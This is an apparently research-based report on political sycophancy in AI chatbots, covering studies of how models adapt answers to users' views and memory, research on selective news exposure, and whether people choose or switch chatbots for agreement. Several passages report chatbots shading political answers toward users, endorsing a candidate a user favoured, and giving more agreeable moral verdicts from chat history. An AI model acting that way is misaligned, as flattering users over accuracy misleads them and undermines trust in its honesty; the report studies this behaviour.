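Timoneda calls each system's pattern of answering, refusing and accommodating its "speech regime". GPT answered almost everyone and adjusted its answers towards the user's views, but only partly for conservatives. It told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, while its answers to strong conservatives averaged near the middle. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and 3% of those to everyone else. DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok usually refused, but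 adapted to the user when they answered. Even so, Mistral's answers stayed liberal and Grok's leaned conservative. The averages for these systems are based on few answers, so they are less reliable than GPT's.

A chatbot's refusal to give an opinion at the end of a conversation may also come too late to keep it neutral. DeepSeek usually declined to say whether abortion should be legal, but by then it had already responded to the user's remarks. Its replies to the last remark averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals, so users could reasonably infer that it agreed with them.

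The systems adapted much less when the evidence or a moral consensus was clear. All six condemned Nazism, even to a sympathiser. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave sceptics and non-sceptics almost the same answer. With sceptics, Gemma avoided taking a position about half the time, and Grok often played down the severity of warming. When asked about pineapple on pizza, every system moved towards the user's preference. Since they can all adapt, their restraint on abortion or climate probably reflects how their developers trained or instructed them.

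### Custom instructions and stored memory

Custom instructions let a user tell a chatbot once what to take into account in every conversation. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, compared custom instructions with memory in ChatGPT-4o. They gave the chatbot statements for or against abortion, gun control, vaccination and diversity programmes, then opened new chats and asked eight questions on other subjects. Its answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often with the conservative statements, and "democracy" and "global" more often with the liberal ones. Custom instructions and memory had similar effects.

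Getting an opinion into ChatGPT's memory was surprisingly difficult. Repeating the statements up to ten times did not make ChatGPT save them. It saved the liberal persona's view on abortion only after eight messages of discussion, though it saved her views on gun control and diversity programmes at once. The study can show that stored opinions carry over to new subjects, but it used too few accounts and questions to show how strongly.

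Most people's histories contain far fewer political statements. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary use from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. They then generated explanations of policies on ten political topics, with and without a student's history, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. On average, the history made no significant difference. But when the model could accurately infer a student's politics, the match was significantly closer than when it could infer nothing, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

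Chat history had a larger effect on moral advice. Jain and colleagues adapted ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Without chat history, 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and 73% of GPT-4.1 Mini's didn't suggest that the user was at fault. Adding a short profile of the student, extracted from their chats, raised this rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may account for much of the increase. Even unrelated conversations made some models' advice more agreeable, so the effect doesn't always require accurate information about the user.

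The Algorithms+Elections Project tested memory under the most realistic conditions. In the four days before the 2026 midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races let a browser extension ask political questions through their own accounts. It asked each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the repetition helped the researchers distinguish the effect of memory from random variation. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether memory was on.

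With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random answer with memory on would favour the user's party more than a random answer with memory off about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if memory had no effect. The answers changed in what they emphasised, while their sources and tone hardly changed. The audit found only two outright recommendations, both with memory on. In one, the chatbot recommended the Democratic candidate to a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy, whereas an answer with memory off had been neutral.

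These results are preliminary and may slightly understate personalisation, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

The Princeton study's shift of 0.10 standard deviations and the 60% to 90% agreement in *AI Pandering* measure different things about ChatGPT, so they do not necessarily contradict each other. The Princeton figure is how much memory changes an answer. The *AI Pandering* figure is the share of conversations that ended in agreement, including those where the chatbot would have agreed with anyone. Comparing the two would require knowing how often ChatGPT accepted the same arguments from a user who expressed no political views.

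The conversations also differed. Bisbee and colleagues' simulated users argued a consistent line until they gave up or decided for themselves that they had won. In the Princeton study, ChatGPT answered set questions in new chats on participants' accounts, with no argument and no hint of the hoped-for answer. Any political clues had to come from its memory, which might contain mostly recipes and work emails. Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as a ceiling because their simulated users expressed their views more clearly than most people do.

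The Princeton result is the better guide when someone asks a single election question without trying to influence the answer. *AI Pandering* is more relevant to a user who argues with a chatbot for half an hour, though its percentages are probably too high. The tenant's case would fall somewhere between the two if she mentioned her rent and then asked a leading question.

### What this does to the motive to switch

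The gain from switching chatbots is the extra agreement a user would get from another chatbot after both had adapted to her. The evidence suggests that adaptation reduces this gain for many users but rarely removes it.

On abortion, for example, a strong liberal who uses GPT-5.5 gets an average answer of 8.40 out of 10 and could hardly find more agreement elsewhere. A strong conservative gets an average of 4.82, so he has a reason to try other chatbots. He might find more agreement from Grok, but it would often refuse to answer. Refusals can also be a reason to switch. A liberal who wants a verdict will almost never get one from Claude, while GPT would give her one she likes.

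A user who switches chatbots loses the old one's stored memory, but this probably matters little for political agreement. Memory barely changed ChatGPT's answers in the Princeton audit, whereas one sentence about the user's politics moved GPT-5 from the Democrats' side to the Republicans' on most partisan questions. A user can type that sentence into any chatbot or save it as a custom instruction. Memory could matter more to someone who wants support in personal quarrels, where Jain and colleagues found much larger effects for some models.

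A provider can also renew a user's reason to switch by changing its model. Timoneda ran the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. When Grok 3 took a position with strong liberals, it averaged 9.2. Grok 4.3 averaged less than 5 with them but still accommodated conservatives. A liberal who was happy with Grok's answers in the winter would have had a reason to leave by the summer, if she asked again and noticed the change.

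## What research on news audiences found about seeking agreement

Whether a disappointed user tries another chatbot depends partly on how much people want agreement in general. Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s, first with speeches and articles, and researchers on news audiences later studied it in cable television, websites and search engines. They found a moderate preference for information that agrees with people's views, which is stronger in experiments than in most people's actual reading.

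### A moderate preference that can reverse

The psychologist Leon Festinger offered the best-known explanation of why people seek agreement in 1957. Two beliefs that clash, such as "I voted for rent control" and "rent control does harm", cause a discomfort that he called cognitive dissonance. People committed to a position can relieve or prevent this discomfort by looking for information that supports their view and neglecting the rest. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) describes an early test in which mothers said whether heredity or environment mattered more to a child's development, then chose a speech to hear. They overwhelmingly chose the one that took their side.

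Jonathan Freedman and David Sears reviewed the evidence in 1965 and found that later laboratory studies contradicted Festinger's theory about as often as they supported it. They accepted that people mostly encounter congenial information in daily life, but argued that this needn't come from a wish for agreement. They made the argument again in 1967, and Iyengar and Hahn (2009) illustrate it in *Red Media, Blue Media* with high-income voters who hear more Republican messages because their friends and neighbours are Republicans. Similarly, if people with different politics use different chatbots, that needn't mean they chose them for agreement.

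Hart and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a meta-analysis, which pools many studies to estimate an average effect. They combined 91 studies from 67 research reports, with just under 8,000 participants in 300 separate groups. Typically, participants stated a view or made a decision and then chose what to read from a short list, half of it congenial. The average effect size, *d*, was 0.36. For a choice between one congenial item and one uncongenial item, *d* corresponds to odds of

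odds = e^(1.81 × d),

which gives 1.92 to 1. About 66% of people would take the congenial item and 34% the other. The last column below makes the same conversion for some of the conditions in the meta-analysis.

| Condition | Groups | *d* | Share choosing the congenial item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 300 | 0.36 | 66% |
| Political issues | 72 | 0.46 | 70% |
| Issues linked to participants' lasting values | 120 | 0.51 | 72% |
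| Other issues | 180 | 0.24 | 61% |
| Congenial information more useful for the task | 17 | 0.54 | 73% |
| Uncongenial information more useful for the task | 11 | −0.39 | 33% |

Hart and colleagues explain the pattern by two competing motives, a wish to defend one's views and a wish to be accurate. The wish to be accurate outweighed the wish to defend when participants could use the other side's material, for instance to prepare for a debate. Personal stakes alone didn't have this effect, since the preference for agreement was about as strong when the issue could affect participants' own lives (0.39) as when it couldn't (0.35). People who were less confident in their position preferred congenial information more strongly than confident people did, which fits the idea that they were looking for reassurance.

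The results varied a lot around the averages, and the reversal is based on only 11 groups. University students made up 84% of the groups, and the median publication date was 1981. The result is good evidence that the preference exists, but we can't infer much from it about how often that preference determines what adults read at home.

### Seeking agreement without avoiding challenge

People may prefer information they agree with because they like support, dislike challenge, or both. If someone has to choose between an article for rent control and one against it, her choice can't show which reason applies. Garrett (2009), in *Echo chambers online?*, separated the two reasons by letting people choose as many stories as they liked and measuring how much support and challenge they expected from each.

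In early 2005, Garrett recruited 727 readers of two partisan American news sites, the left-wing AlterNet and the right-wing WorldNetDaily. They picked the issue that interested them most from gay marriage, Social Security reform and civil liberties. Software then showed them a headline, a source and a two-line excerpt for each of five current stories on that issue, and they ticked the ones they wanted to read. They rated how far they expected each story to support their view, and how far the opposing view, on scales from 2 to 10. They then had 15 minutes to read the stories they had chosen while the software timed them.

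Readers' odds of choosing a story rose by about 28% for each extra point of support they expected from it. The odds fell by about 6% for each extra point of challenge they expected, though chance might explain that drop. Once they had opened a story, readers spent about 9% longer on it for each extra point of challenge they found, compared with 2% for each point of support. They may have spent some of the time on challenging stories looking for faults.

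These readers already used partisan sites, and three-fifths of them called themselves strong partisans, about three times the national share. Since even they hardly avoided opposing stories, most people probably don't either. But these readers could choose an opposing story without giving up a friendly one. Garrett expected that people who had to choose between an almost wholly supportive source and an almost wholly hostile one would choose the supportive one.

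The difference between wanting support and avoiding opposing views matters for chatbots because many of their answers contain both sides. A user who mainly wants support for their view on rent control can find it in a balanced answer and ignore the rest. Only someone who dislikes seeing the opposing case has a strong reason to prefer a chatbot that leaves it out.

### What people pick in experiments and what they read

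In spring 2006, Iyengar and Hahn showed 1,023 registered American voters headlines from a live news feed, four at a time, and asked them to pick one report to read or answer "can't say". For about three-quarters of the voters, a computer randomly attached the logo of Fox News, CNN, NPR (American public radio) or the BBC to each headline. The rest saw no logos. Since the headlines were otherwise the same, any difference in how often people chose a story had to come from its logo.

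In one experiment, Republicans strongly preferred stories labelled Fox and picked a given CNN or NPR story only about 10% of the time. Democrats avoided Fox but had no single favourite among the other outlets. The labels mattered most for stories about politics, race and the Iraq war, but the Fox logo also nearly doubled Republicans' interest in travel and sports stories, where a wish for agreement is unlikely to explain the choice. Some of the effect may therefore reflect habit or trust in a familiar brand, and the experiment can't separate these from a wish to hear one's own views.

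People's recorded browsing looks much less partisan. Guess (2021), in *(Almost) Everything in Moderation*, calculated the average political slant of the sites each person in a large American sample visited, then compared the distributions of these averages for Democrats and Republicans. They overlapped by nearly 65% in 2015 and by roughly 50% in 2016, an election year. Most people had fairly moderate news diets, but a small group of partisans accounted for a disproportionate share of the traffic to slanted sites.

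Overlap in the sites that Democrats and Republicans visit may not be good evidence of a taste for balance. In *Partisan Enclaves and Information Bazaars*, on the Journal of Politics blog, Tyler, Grimmer and Iyengar report on the browsing of about 1,000 American adults over 99 days of the 2016 campaign. Democrats and Republicans overlapped mostly on Yahoo, MSN and AOL, portals that people visit for email, games and celebrity gossip. They rarely overlapped on sites that people visit mainly for news. Republicans also read far more political news than usual when the FBI reopened its investigation of Hillary Clinton, and Democrats did the same when a tape emerged of Donald Trump boasting about making unwanted sexual advances. People can therefore prefer congenial news even if the news they read is balanced on average. Their preference may affect when they read, or which stories they open on a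 site that everybody uses.

Television news audiences are more segregated along partisan lines than online news audiences. Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*. According to the News Media Alliance, a trade association of news publishers, they found that about 17% of Americans are in partisan-segregated news audiences on television, roughly four times as many as online. Television viewers were also more likely to keep the same partisan news diet from month to month, and they concentrated more on their preferred sources.

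None of these records includes what people saw but did not choose. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) collected this information for *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*. During the 2018 and 2020 American elections, volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the Google results shown on their screens. The researchers also collected the links they followed and their wider browsing history. Each news site had a score from −1, if only Democrats in a large panel of Twitter users shared it, to +1, if only Republicans did. The table gives the difference in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

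| What the researchers measured | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites that Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News sites they followed from Google's results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| News sites in all their browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Users chose more partisan news than Google showed them. The gap in what Google showed users in 2020 was about as large as the gap between the scores of the Washington Post and the New York Times. Most of this small difference disappeared once Robertson and colleagues accounted for users' demographics and search terms, so there was little sign that Google was tailoring results to users' politics. Strong Republicans followed more right-leaning results than independents did, even after similar searches, but strong Democrats did not differ clearly from independents.

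Search engines may make news sites' audiences more politically mixed. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) reports that visitors who reached news sites through Google Search were more politically varied than those who arrived in other ways.

### From choosing a source to wording a question

A search engine that favors neither left nor right can still give people what they want to hear, because its results depend on what they search for. Leung and Urminsky (2025) tested this in 21 studies in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. Users' beliefs influence the terms they search for, and search algorithms return results that closely match those terms. Someone who thinks rent control works may search for "benefits of rent control" without meaning to avoid its drawbacks, find a page of benefits, and see no reason to change her mind.

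The effect also held for ChatGPT. According to Tulane business school's Freeman Magazine, the chatbot often briefly mentioned opposing views, but users' beliefs still grew stronger in the direction their question was slanted. Encouraging people to search more or consider other perspectives had little effect. When Leung and Urminsky built a search engine and a chatbot that gave broader answers however a question was worded, users became more willing to revise their beliefs. Scientific American reports that participants found the broader results just as useful and relevant as the usual ones, which suggests that they were not strongly averse to having their views challenged.

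Narrow questions do not always entrench mistakes. *Can "Googling" correct misbelief?* describes an experiment in which people were given different goals for searching online about a piece of misinformation. Searching reduced false belief on average whatever the goal, and the reduction was largest among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and had been told to look for confirmation. This may differ from the narrow-search result because a slanted query does most harm when the web has plenty of respectable material on both sides. If nearly every good source contradicts a claim, even a search for support will turn up corrections. Neither experiment tested that explanation.

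Chatting may encourage slanted questions more than typing keywords does. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 Americans to research universal health care, student debt or funding for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with federal immigration enforcement. Some used a conventional search page and others a chat system running on a 2023 version of GPT-4. Both drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents. Queries that leaned towards the user's view outnumbered those that leaned against it by 1.5% of the user's queries in web search and by 15% to 16% in chat. Chat users also wrote longer, more opinionated messages. One began a question about student loans by complaining that American colleges are overpriced and greedy.

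That comparison probably exaggerates how much more selective chat users were overall. Web searchers could also be selective when they clicked on results, and on average they opened 4.5 articles that supported their views and 3.3 that opposed them. Leaving neutral articles aside, this is a lean of about 15 percentage points, similar to the lean in the chat users' queries. Chat may have led people to be selective when they asked questions instead of when they clicked, without making them much more selective overall. The two groups' opinions and essays were also similar, although chat users afterwards favoured a supporting article over an opposing one more strongly than web searchers did.

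In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave some users a chat system that shared their view and others one that opposed it. The lean in queries rose to 43% with the agreeing system, compared with 16% for a neutral one and 12% for the opposing one. The agreeing system thus led users to seek more agreement, while the opposing one did little to broaden their questions. Users of the agreeing system also did not see it as clearly more biased than the neutral one, while users of the opposing system noticed its bias. The tenant might likewise notice a bias against her and miss one in her favour.

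Later work with ChatGPT found that people were less selective in the questions they asked. *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* covers three online studies. In the first, two samples of just over 500 people wrote political prompts, which showed only limited evidence that people sought agreement and none that they avoided the other side. In the second, 970 people received an answer that agreed with them, disagreed with them or was balanced. They rated the disagreeing answers least credible, and those answers made them seek more information that matched their views. In the third, 495 people chose among arguments that ChatGPT had previewed, and they picked more that agreed with them than disagreed.

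The second of these results is the most relevant to choosing a chatbot for agreement, because someone who asks another chatbot often does so after an unwelcome answer. The older evidence is less clear. Hart and colleagues found that people whose view had just been challenged showed no stronger preference for agreement than people whose view hadn't been. Someone who wants a friendlier answer from ChatGPT also may not open a rival product to get one.

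### What should carry over to chatbots

People's moderate preference for material that supports their views should extend to their choice of chatbot, since it has appeared with speeches, headlines and ChatGPT's own arguments. Their weaker aversion to material that challenges their views probably extends to chatbots too. These tendencies suggest that many users will be content with a chatbot that gives both sides, as Gemini usually did in the Washington Post's test, because it still gives them arguments they can use.

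The outlet-label experiment is harder to apply to chatbots. Iyengar and Hahn's voters could see a source and a headline before they chose, and most knew Fox's political leaning. A chatbot user sees the answer only after asking. A chatbot's brand is also a poorer guide to its politics; Truth Search's answers, for example, did not match its branding. Users therefore have less information when choosing a chatbot, and must rely more on how they word a question or what they do after an answer they dislike to be selective. Experiments that let people choose directly between chatbots can test whether labels matter there too.

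Most people use a chatbot for many things besides politics, so it resembles Yahoo or AOL more than Fox. People who come for help with homework or a spreadsheet will ask their political questions in the same place, so Democrats and Republicans can share a product without having chosen it for balance. But the results for travel stories in Iyengar and Hahn's experiment suggest that if a chatbot acquires a strong political reputation, some people may avoid it even for nonpolitical tasks, such as finding recipes.

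Privacy may affect the preference for agreement less than one would expect. Nobody sees which answers a chatbot user discards, so the user doesn't have to look open-minded. In the meta-analysis, the preference was stronger when participants were anonymous (0.45 against 0.32), but the difference disappeared once Hart and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies. They also thought existing research couldn't properly test the effect of wanting to impress others.

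The mixed news diets found in browsing studies are the finding least certain to hold for chatbot users. Search pages and portals put competing outlets next to each other, so readers come across sources they didn't set out to find. A chatbot combines its material into one answer, with no rival's answer beside it. In that respect, someone who asks only one chatbot is more like a loyal viewer of one cable channel than a typical web reader, and how much she hears from the other side depends on what that chatbot includes.

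## Which chatbot people choose, and whether they switch

When researchers let Americans choose between chatbots, politics affects the choice, especially when the chatbots' political leanings are easy to see. In everyday life the effect is much weaker. Most people regularly use only one chatbot, and most users in both parties have used ChatGPT.

### A paid choice among four models

The most direct evidence comes from a 2026 working paper by Heseltine, Bail, Törnberg, Schimmel and Barrie, *Political identity drives choice of large language models*. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) summarises its design and main results. 1,884 American participants evaluated answers from four AI systems, including Grok and Claude. Later they picked a system again, this time with a reward for accuracy. Participants were randomly assigned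 to see either brand names or neutral labels, and to begin with either political or general-knowledge questions.

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the later, paid one.

These gaps are easier to picture with only two models, one congenial to each party. If the gap is *g*, the share of people who choose the model on their own side is

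(1 + g) / 2.

A gap of 10.3 points then means about 55% choose the congenial model, and a gap of 19.9 points means about 60% do. In the meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues, about 70% chose the congenial item on political issues. The preference may be weaker here because two chatbots differ less than speeches for and against rent control. Törnberg and colleagues point out that the same gap can occur when people care a lot about small differences or a little about large ones.

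A reward for accuracy didn't make people set their politics aside. The partisan gap was larger in the paid task, but this doesn't mean that money increased partisanship, because participants had already evaluated the systems by then. A Republican who believes Grok is the most truthful chatbot would choose it to earn the reward, and would end up with a congenial chatbot without having looked for one. Some of the sorting in this experiment may therefore come from trust rather than from a search for agreement.

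Participants were also loyal. In the paid task, 71% returned to a model they had preferred before, whereas random choice among four models would produce 25%. Törnberg and colleagues turn such rates into a score for the pull of an earlier choice,

ρ = ln((M − 1)p / (1 − p)),

where *M* is the number of models and *p* is the share of people who repeat their choice. The score is 0 if people choose at random. It was 1.72 for participants who saw neutral labels and 2.31 for those who saw brand names, which correspond to repeat rates of about 65% and 77%.

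Most of the loyalty therefore didn't depend on brand names. Participants who saw neutral labels could only go by the answers, so they must have liked something about the answers, such as their style, quality or politics. Knowing the brand raised loyalty by about 12 percentage points. It is less clear whether brand names also widened the gap between the parties, because Törnberg and colleagues report the partisan gaps only for all participants together. A Republican might choose Grok because he likes its answers or because he knows Elon Musk owns it.

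### Choosing a fact-checker by its sources

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, made the chatbots' politics much more obvious. They built two fact-checking bots on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news sites and had instructions to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other did the same with right-leaning sites and principles. Both had to cite fact-checking organisations such as Snopes where they could.

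In the second of two studies, 293 American adults chose one of the bots and used it to check eight political headlines, half of them false. The researchers listed five example outlets for each bot, such as the Guardian and MSNBC for the left bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right bot, but didn't call either bot liberal or conservative.

| Participants | Chose the left bot | Chose the right bot |
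|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 88.8% | 11.2% |
| Moderates | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Conservatives | 35.8% | 64.2% |

The moderates' choices suggest that conservatives were no less partisan than liberals here, though they may appear less so. Three-quarters of moderates chose the left bot, so its outlets probably had broader appeal. Conservatives were 40 points less likely than moderates to choose it, while liberals were only 13 points more likely, partly because their share could hardly go much higher. The figure for conservatives is fairly imprecise because there were only about 106 of them.

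If liberals and conservatives count equally, about 76% chose the congenial bot. The equivalent figure for the four commercial models was about 60% even in the paid task. The outlet lists are the most likely reason for the difference, because most Americans know which side Fox News is on but can't infer a chatbot's politics from a name like Gemini. But participants in He and colleagues' study had only two options and received $4 whether or not their judgements were accurate, which may also have made politics matter more.

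The choice of bot had less effect on what people believed. In the first study, 412 other participants asked each of the two bots about four headlines. In both studies, participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after asking a bot about it. The table gives the average change in rating.

| Headline and verdict | Study 1, both bots | Study 2, chosen bot |
|---|---|---|
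| True headline, bot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, bot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, bot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, bot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Participants generally followed the bot's verdict whether or not they shared its politics. The main exception in the first study was that trust in true headlines favouring the other side rose less if the bot seemed politically distant from the participant. This pattern did not appear for false headlines.

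When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell by about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. The right-leaning bot made this mistake a little more often, judging 80% to 86% of true headlines correctly, compared with 88% to 91% for the left-leaning bot. The two were closer on false headlines. Conservatives who chose the right-leaning bot therefore got somewhat less accurate verdicts.

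In this experiment, people who picked a chatbot for its politics rarely got a more favorable verdict, because both chatbots judged most headlines correctly. They still found out that many of the headlines that suited them were false. That may not hold for chatbots whose makers don't require them to consult fact-checkers.

### Grok and Perplexity on X

On the social network X, researchers can observe people choosing between chatbots without having asked them to. A user can tag Grok or Perplexity in a reply to a post and ask whether the post is true. Indicator, a news site, reports that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in the six months after X integrated it.

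*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) draws on about 1.67 million requests in English, from February to September 2025, in which X users asked Grok or Perplexity to check a fact. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. The mix of people on X can't be the only reason for Grok's Republican majority, since Perplexity should then have had one too. So the two parties favour different bots, but the records don't include people's reasons. Some may choose based on whether they trust Musk, and others may never have heard that Perplexity answers on X.

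Both bots were more likely to rate posts as inaccurate when they came from Republican-leaning accounts, so Republicans who preferred Grok were not choosing a bot that favored their side. Users of both parties also asked for more checks on posts by Republicans. Democrats may have been looking for opponents' errors, while Republicans may have been checking their own side or hoping to see it vindicated.

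When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. In the remaining third or so, they differed less sharply. A user who disliked one bot's verdict would therefore have had roughly a one-in-seven chance of getting the opposite verdict from the other. This estimate is rough because posts that attract two fact-checks may be more disputed than most.

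These disagreements aren't necessarily political. Renault and colleagues compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the humans agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. Many of the posts were evidently hard to judge, even for careful people.

Renault and colleagues also tested the effect of the brand name in a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. This is better evidence of a brand effect than the usage records, in which people may have been reacting to the bots' past answers.

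X is an unusual place to ask a chatbot a question because other people can read the answer. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of public exchanges with Grok, found that users often call on it to settle political arguments. One user asked Grok which of three Nigerian politicians, Tinubu, Obi or Atiku, it would choose. Someone who wants to win a public argument needs a verdict that their opponents will accept, so they may prefer a bot with a reputation for neutrality to one known to take their side. A tenant who asks about rent control in private doesn't need an answer that opponents will accept.

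### One regular chatbot for most people

Few people use more than one chatbot, at least on phones. According to *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a brief from the app-tracking firm Apptopia, 86% of American users used only one chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026, 11% used two and 3% used three or more. A person counted as a user of an app only if they opened it at least five times in a month.

This fits the earlier estimate, from Pew's survey, that the average user has tried about 2.4 of seven chatbots. People try several and settle on one. Apptopia's figures also show more people with several apps when it counts anyone who opened an app even once. Some surveys have found otherwise. Inflection AI's *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* (2026) found that most respondents use several chatbots, but the company calls them "an enthusiastic crowd", and they own far more gadgets than most people.

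The 86% may overstate loyalty because Apptopia counts only phone apps. Someone who uses ChatGPT on his phone, Copilot at the office and Grok through replies on X could appear as a user of one app. The figure is also weak evidence about the tenant's method, because Apptopia would class her as a single-app user if she asked three chatbots about rent control once and never returned to two of them.

People who download a rival chatbot don't usually leave their old one. Apptopia compared how much time four groups of users spent in their original chatbot in the 30 days before and after the download. Grok users who added ChatGPT or Claude spent more time in their original chatbot afterward, as did Claude users who added ChatGPT. Only ChatGPT users who added Claude spent less, by 13.5%. People may try new apps when they have more work for a chatbot, so the increases don't show that trying a rival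 makes people more loyal.

Apptopia attributes the low rate of multi-homing, or using more than one chatbot, to the products' similarity. The models do much the same things, and when one company adds a feature, its competitors soon follow. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* partly disagrees, describing consumers who switch chatbots by task and use both ChatGPT and Gemini heavily for shopping and entertainment. Neither account describes people switching because of political answers.

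### Party and product

Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to use chatbots. In Pew's February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats, including independents who lean towards each party, ever use one. EMI Research Solutions, a market research firm, found that 43% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans were familiar with ChatGPT.

Pew's totals also limit how much Republicans and Democrats could have differed in which chatbots they used. 49% of adults used any chatbot and 44% used ChatGPT, so about 5% used chatbots but not ChatGPT. Republicans made up 45% of the sample, so Republican chatbot users were about 22% of all adults. Even if that entire 5% were Republicans, about 77% of Republican chatbot users (17 of the 22 points) would still have used ChatGPT. The same calculation for Democrats gives about 80%.

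Grok and Claude, the two brands that divided participants in the choice experiment, had far fewer users. Only 8% of adults used Grok, so even if all of them were Republicans, nearly two-thirds of Republican chatbot users had never used it. Only 6% used Claude, so at most a quarter of Democratic chatbot users had used it. These limits apply to people who "ever use" a chatbot, and the parties may differ more in which chatbot they use most. Some people who tag Grok on X may also not think of themselves as Grok users.

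Even a clear difference between the parties could have causes other than politics. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) shows that 10% of adults under 30 and 1% of those aged 65 and over use Claude, compared with 9% and 3% for Grok. Younger Americans tend to be more Democratic than older ones, so age alone could make Claude's users more Democratic than Grok's.

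Work can have a similar effect. *The Politics of AI*, which uses a Gallup panel of American workers, found that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025. The difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for education and jobs. The paper measured how often people use AI rather than which brand they use, but partisan differences in brand could also reflect education and jobs. In Pew's survey, 38% of employed adults used chatbots for work tasks, and for many of them an employer probably chose the product.

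People's plans for using chatbots in elections suggest no great demand from partisans either. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 17% of voters backing Republicans for Congress and 15% of those backing Democrats thought they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 9% of undecided voters. Undecided voters have the most to learn, so the gap could mean that some partisans want support for a choice they have already made, but it could equally mean that undecided voters are less interested in politics.

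### What it costs to move

The main chatbots have free versions, so the barriers to switching are mostly habit and stored history. In the choice experiment, most participants returned to an earlier favourite even though they had no account to close and no history to lose. Törnberg and colleagues caution that repeat choice can reflect not only inertia but also lasting preferences, perceived quality or political fit, so the 71% figure does not measure the barriers to switching.

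Many people also use whatever chatbot their device offers. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* attributes the use of Google Assistant to years of default placement on Android phones, and predicts that those users will move to Gemini, which is replacing it. They would then get Gemini's balanced answers on rent control without comparing Gemini with another chatbot.

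Stored history makes switching chatbots harder over time. A chatbot that knows a user's job, family and unfinished projects is more useful than one that knows nothing about her, and she loses this advantage if she switches. During a boycott of ChatGPT in March 2026, FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reported analysts' advice to export past conversations before deleting them. An export preserves the record, but it makes switching easier only if the new chatbot can use the file.

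Losing a chatbot's memory by switching should have little effect on the political answers a user gets, since memory made little difference in the Algorithms+Elections Project's audit. The main reason to stay is that the memory is useful for other things. A conservative who dislikes ChatGPT's answer on taxes may keep using it because it has saved his preferences for invoices.

Services that run several models at once make it very easy to take a political question to another chatbot. On Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, five models answer the same question side by side. When asked which American party they would vote for, Grok 4.1 Fast chose the Republicans for their support of economic freedom and less regulation, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose the Democrats. The companies' own apps usually decline to make such choices, so such a service may also give users endorsements that they couldn't get from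 those apps.

But a side-by-side display makes it harder to forget the answers one didn't like. The tenant who asked three chatbots in separate tabs could close two of them, while on a multi-model page she would see the disagreement whenever she looked at the answer she wanted. Some people also use these services to compare answers, so the existence of these services doesn't show how many people use them to find support.

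### Leaving a company over its conduct

Users can leave a chatbot quickly and in large numbers, as the "QuitGPT" campaign to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions showed in early 2026. Anthropic had refused to loosen its limits on military uses of Claude, and on 27 February it lost its Pentagon contract. OpenAI replaced it in a deal worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

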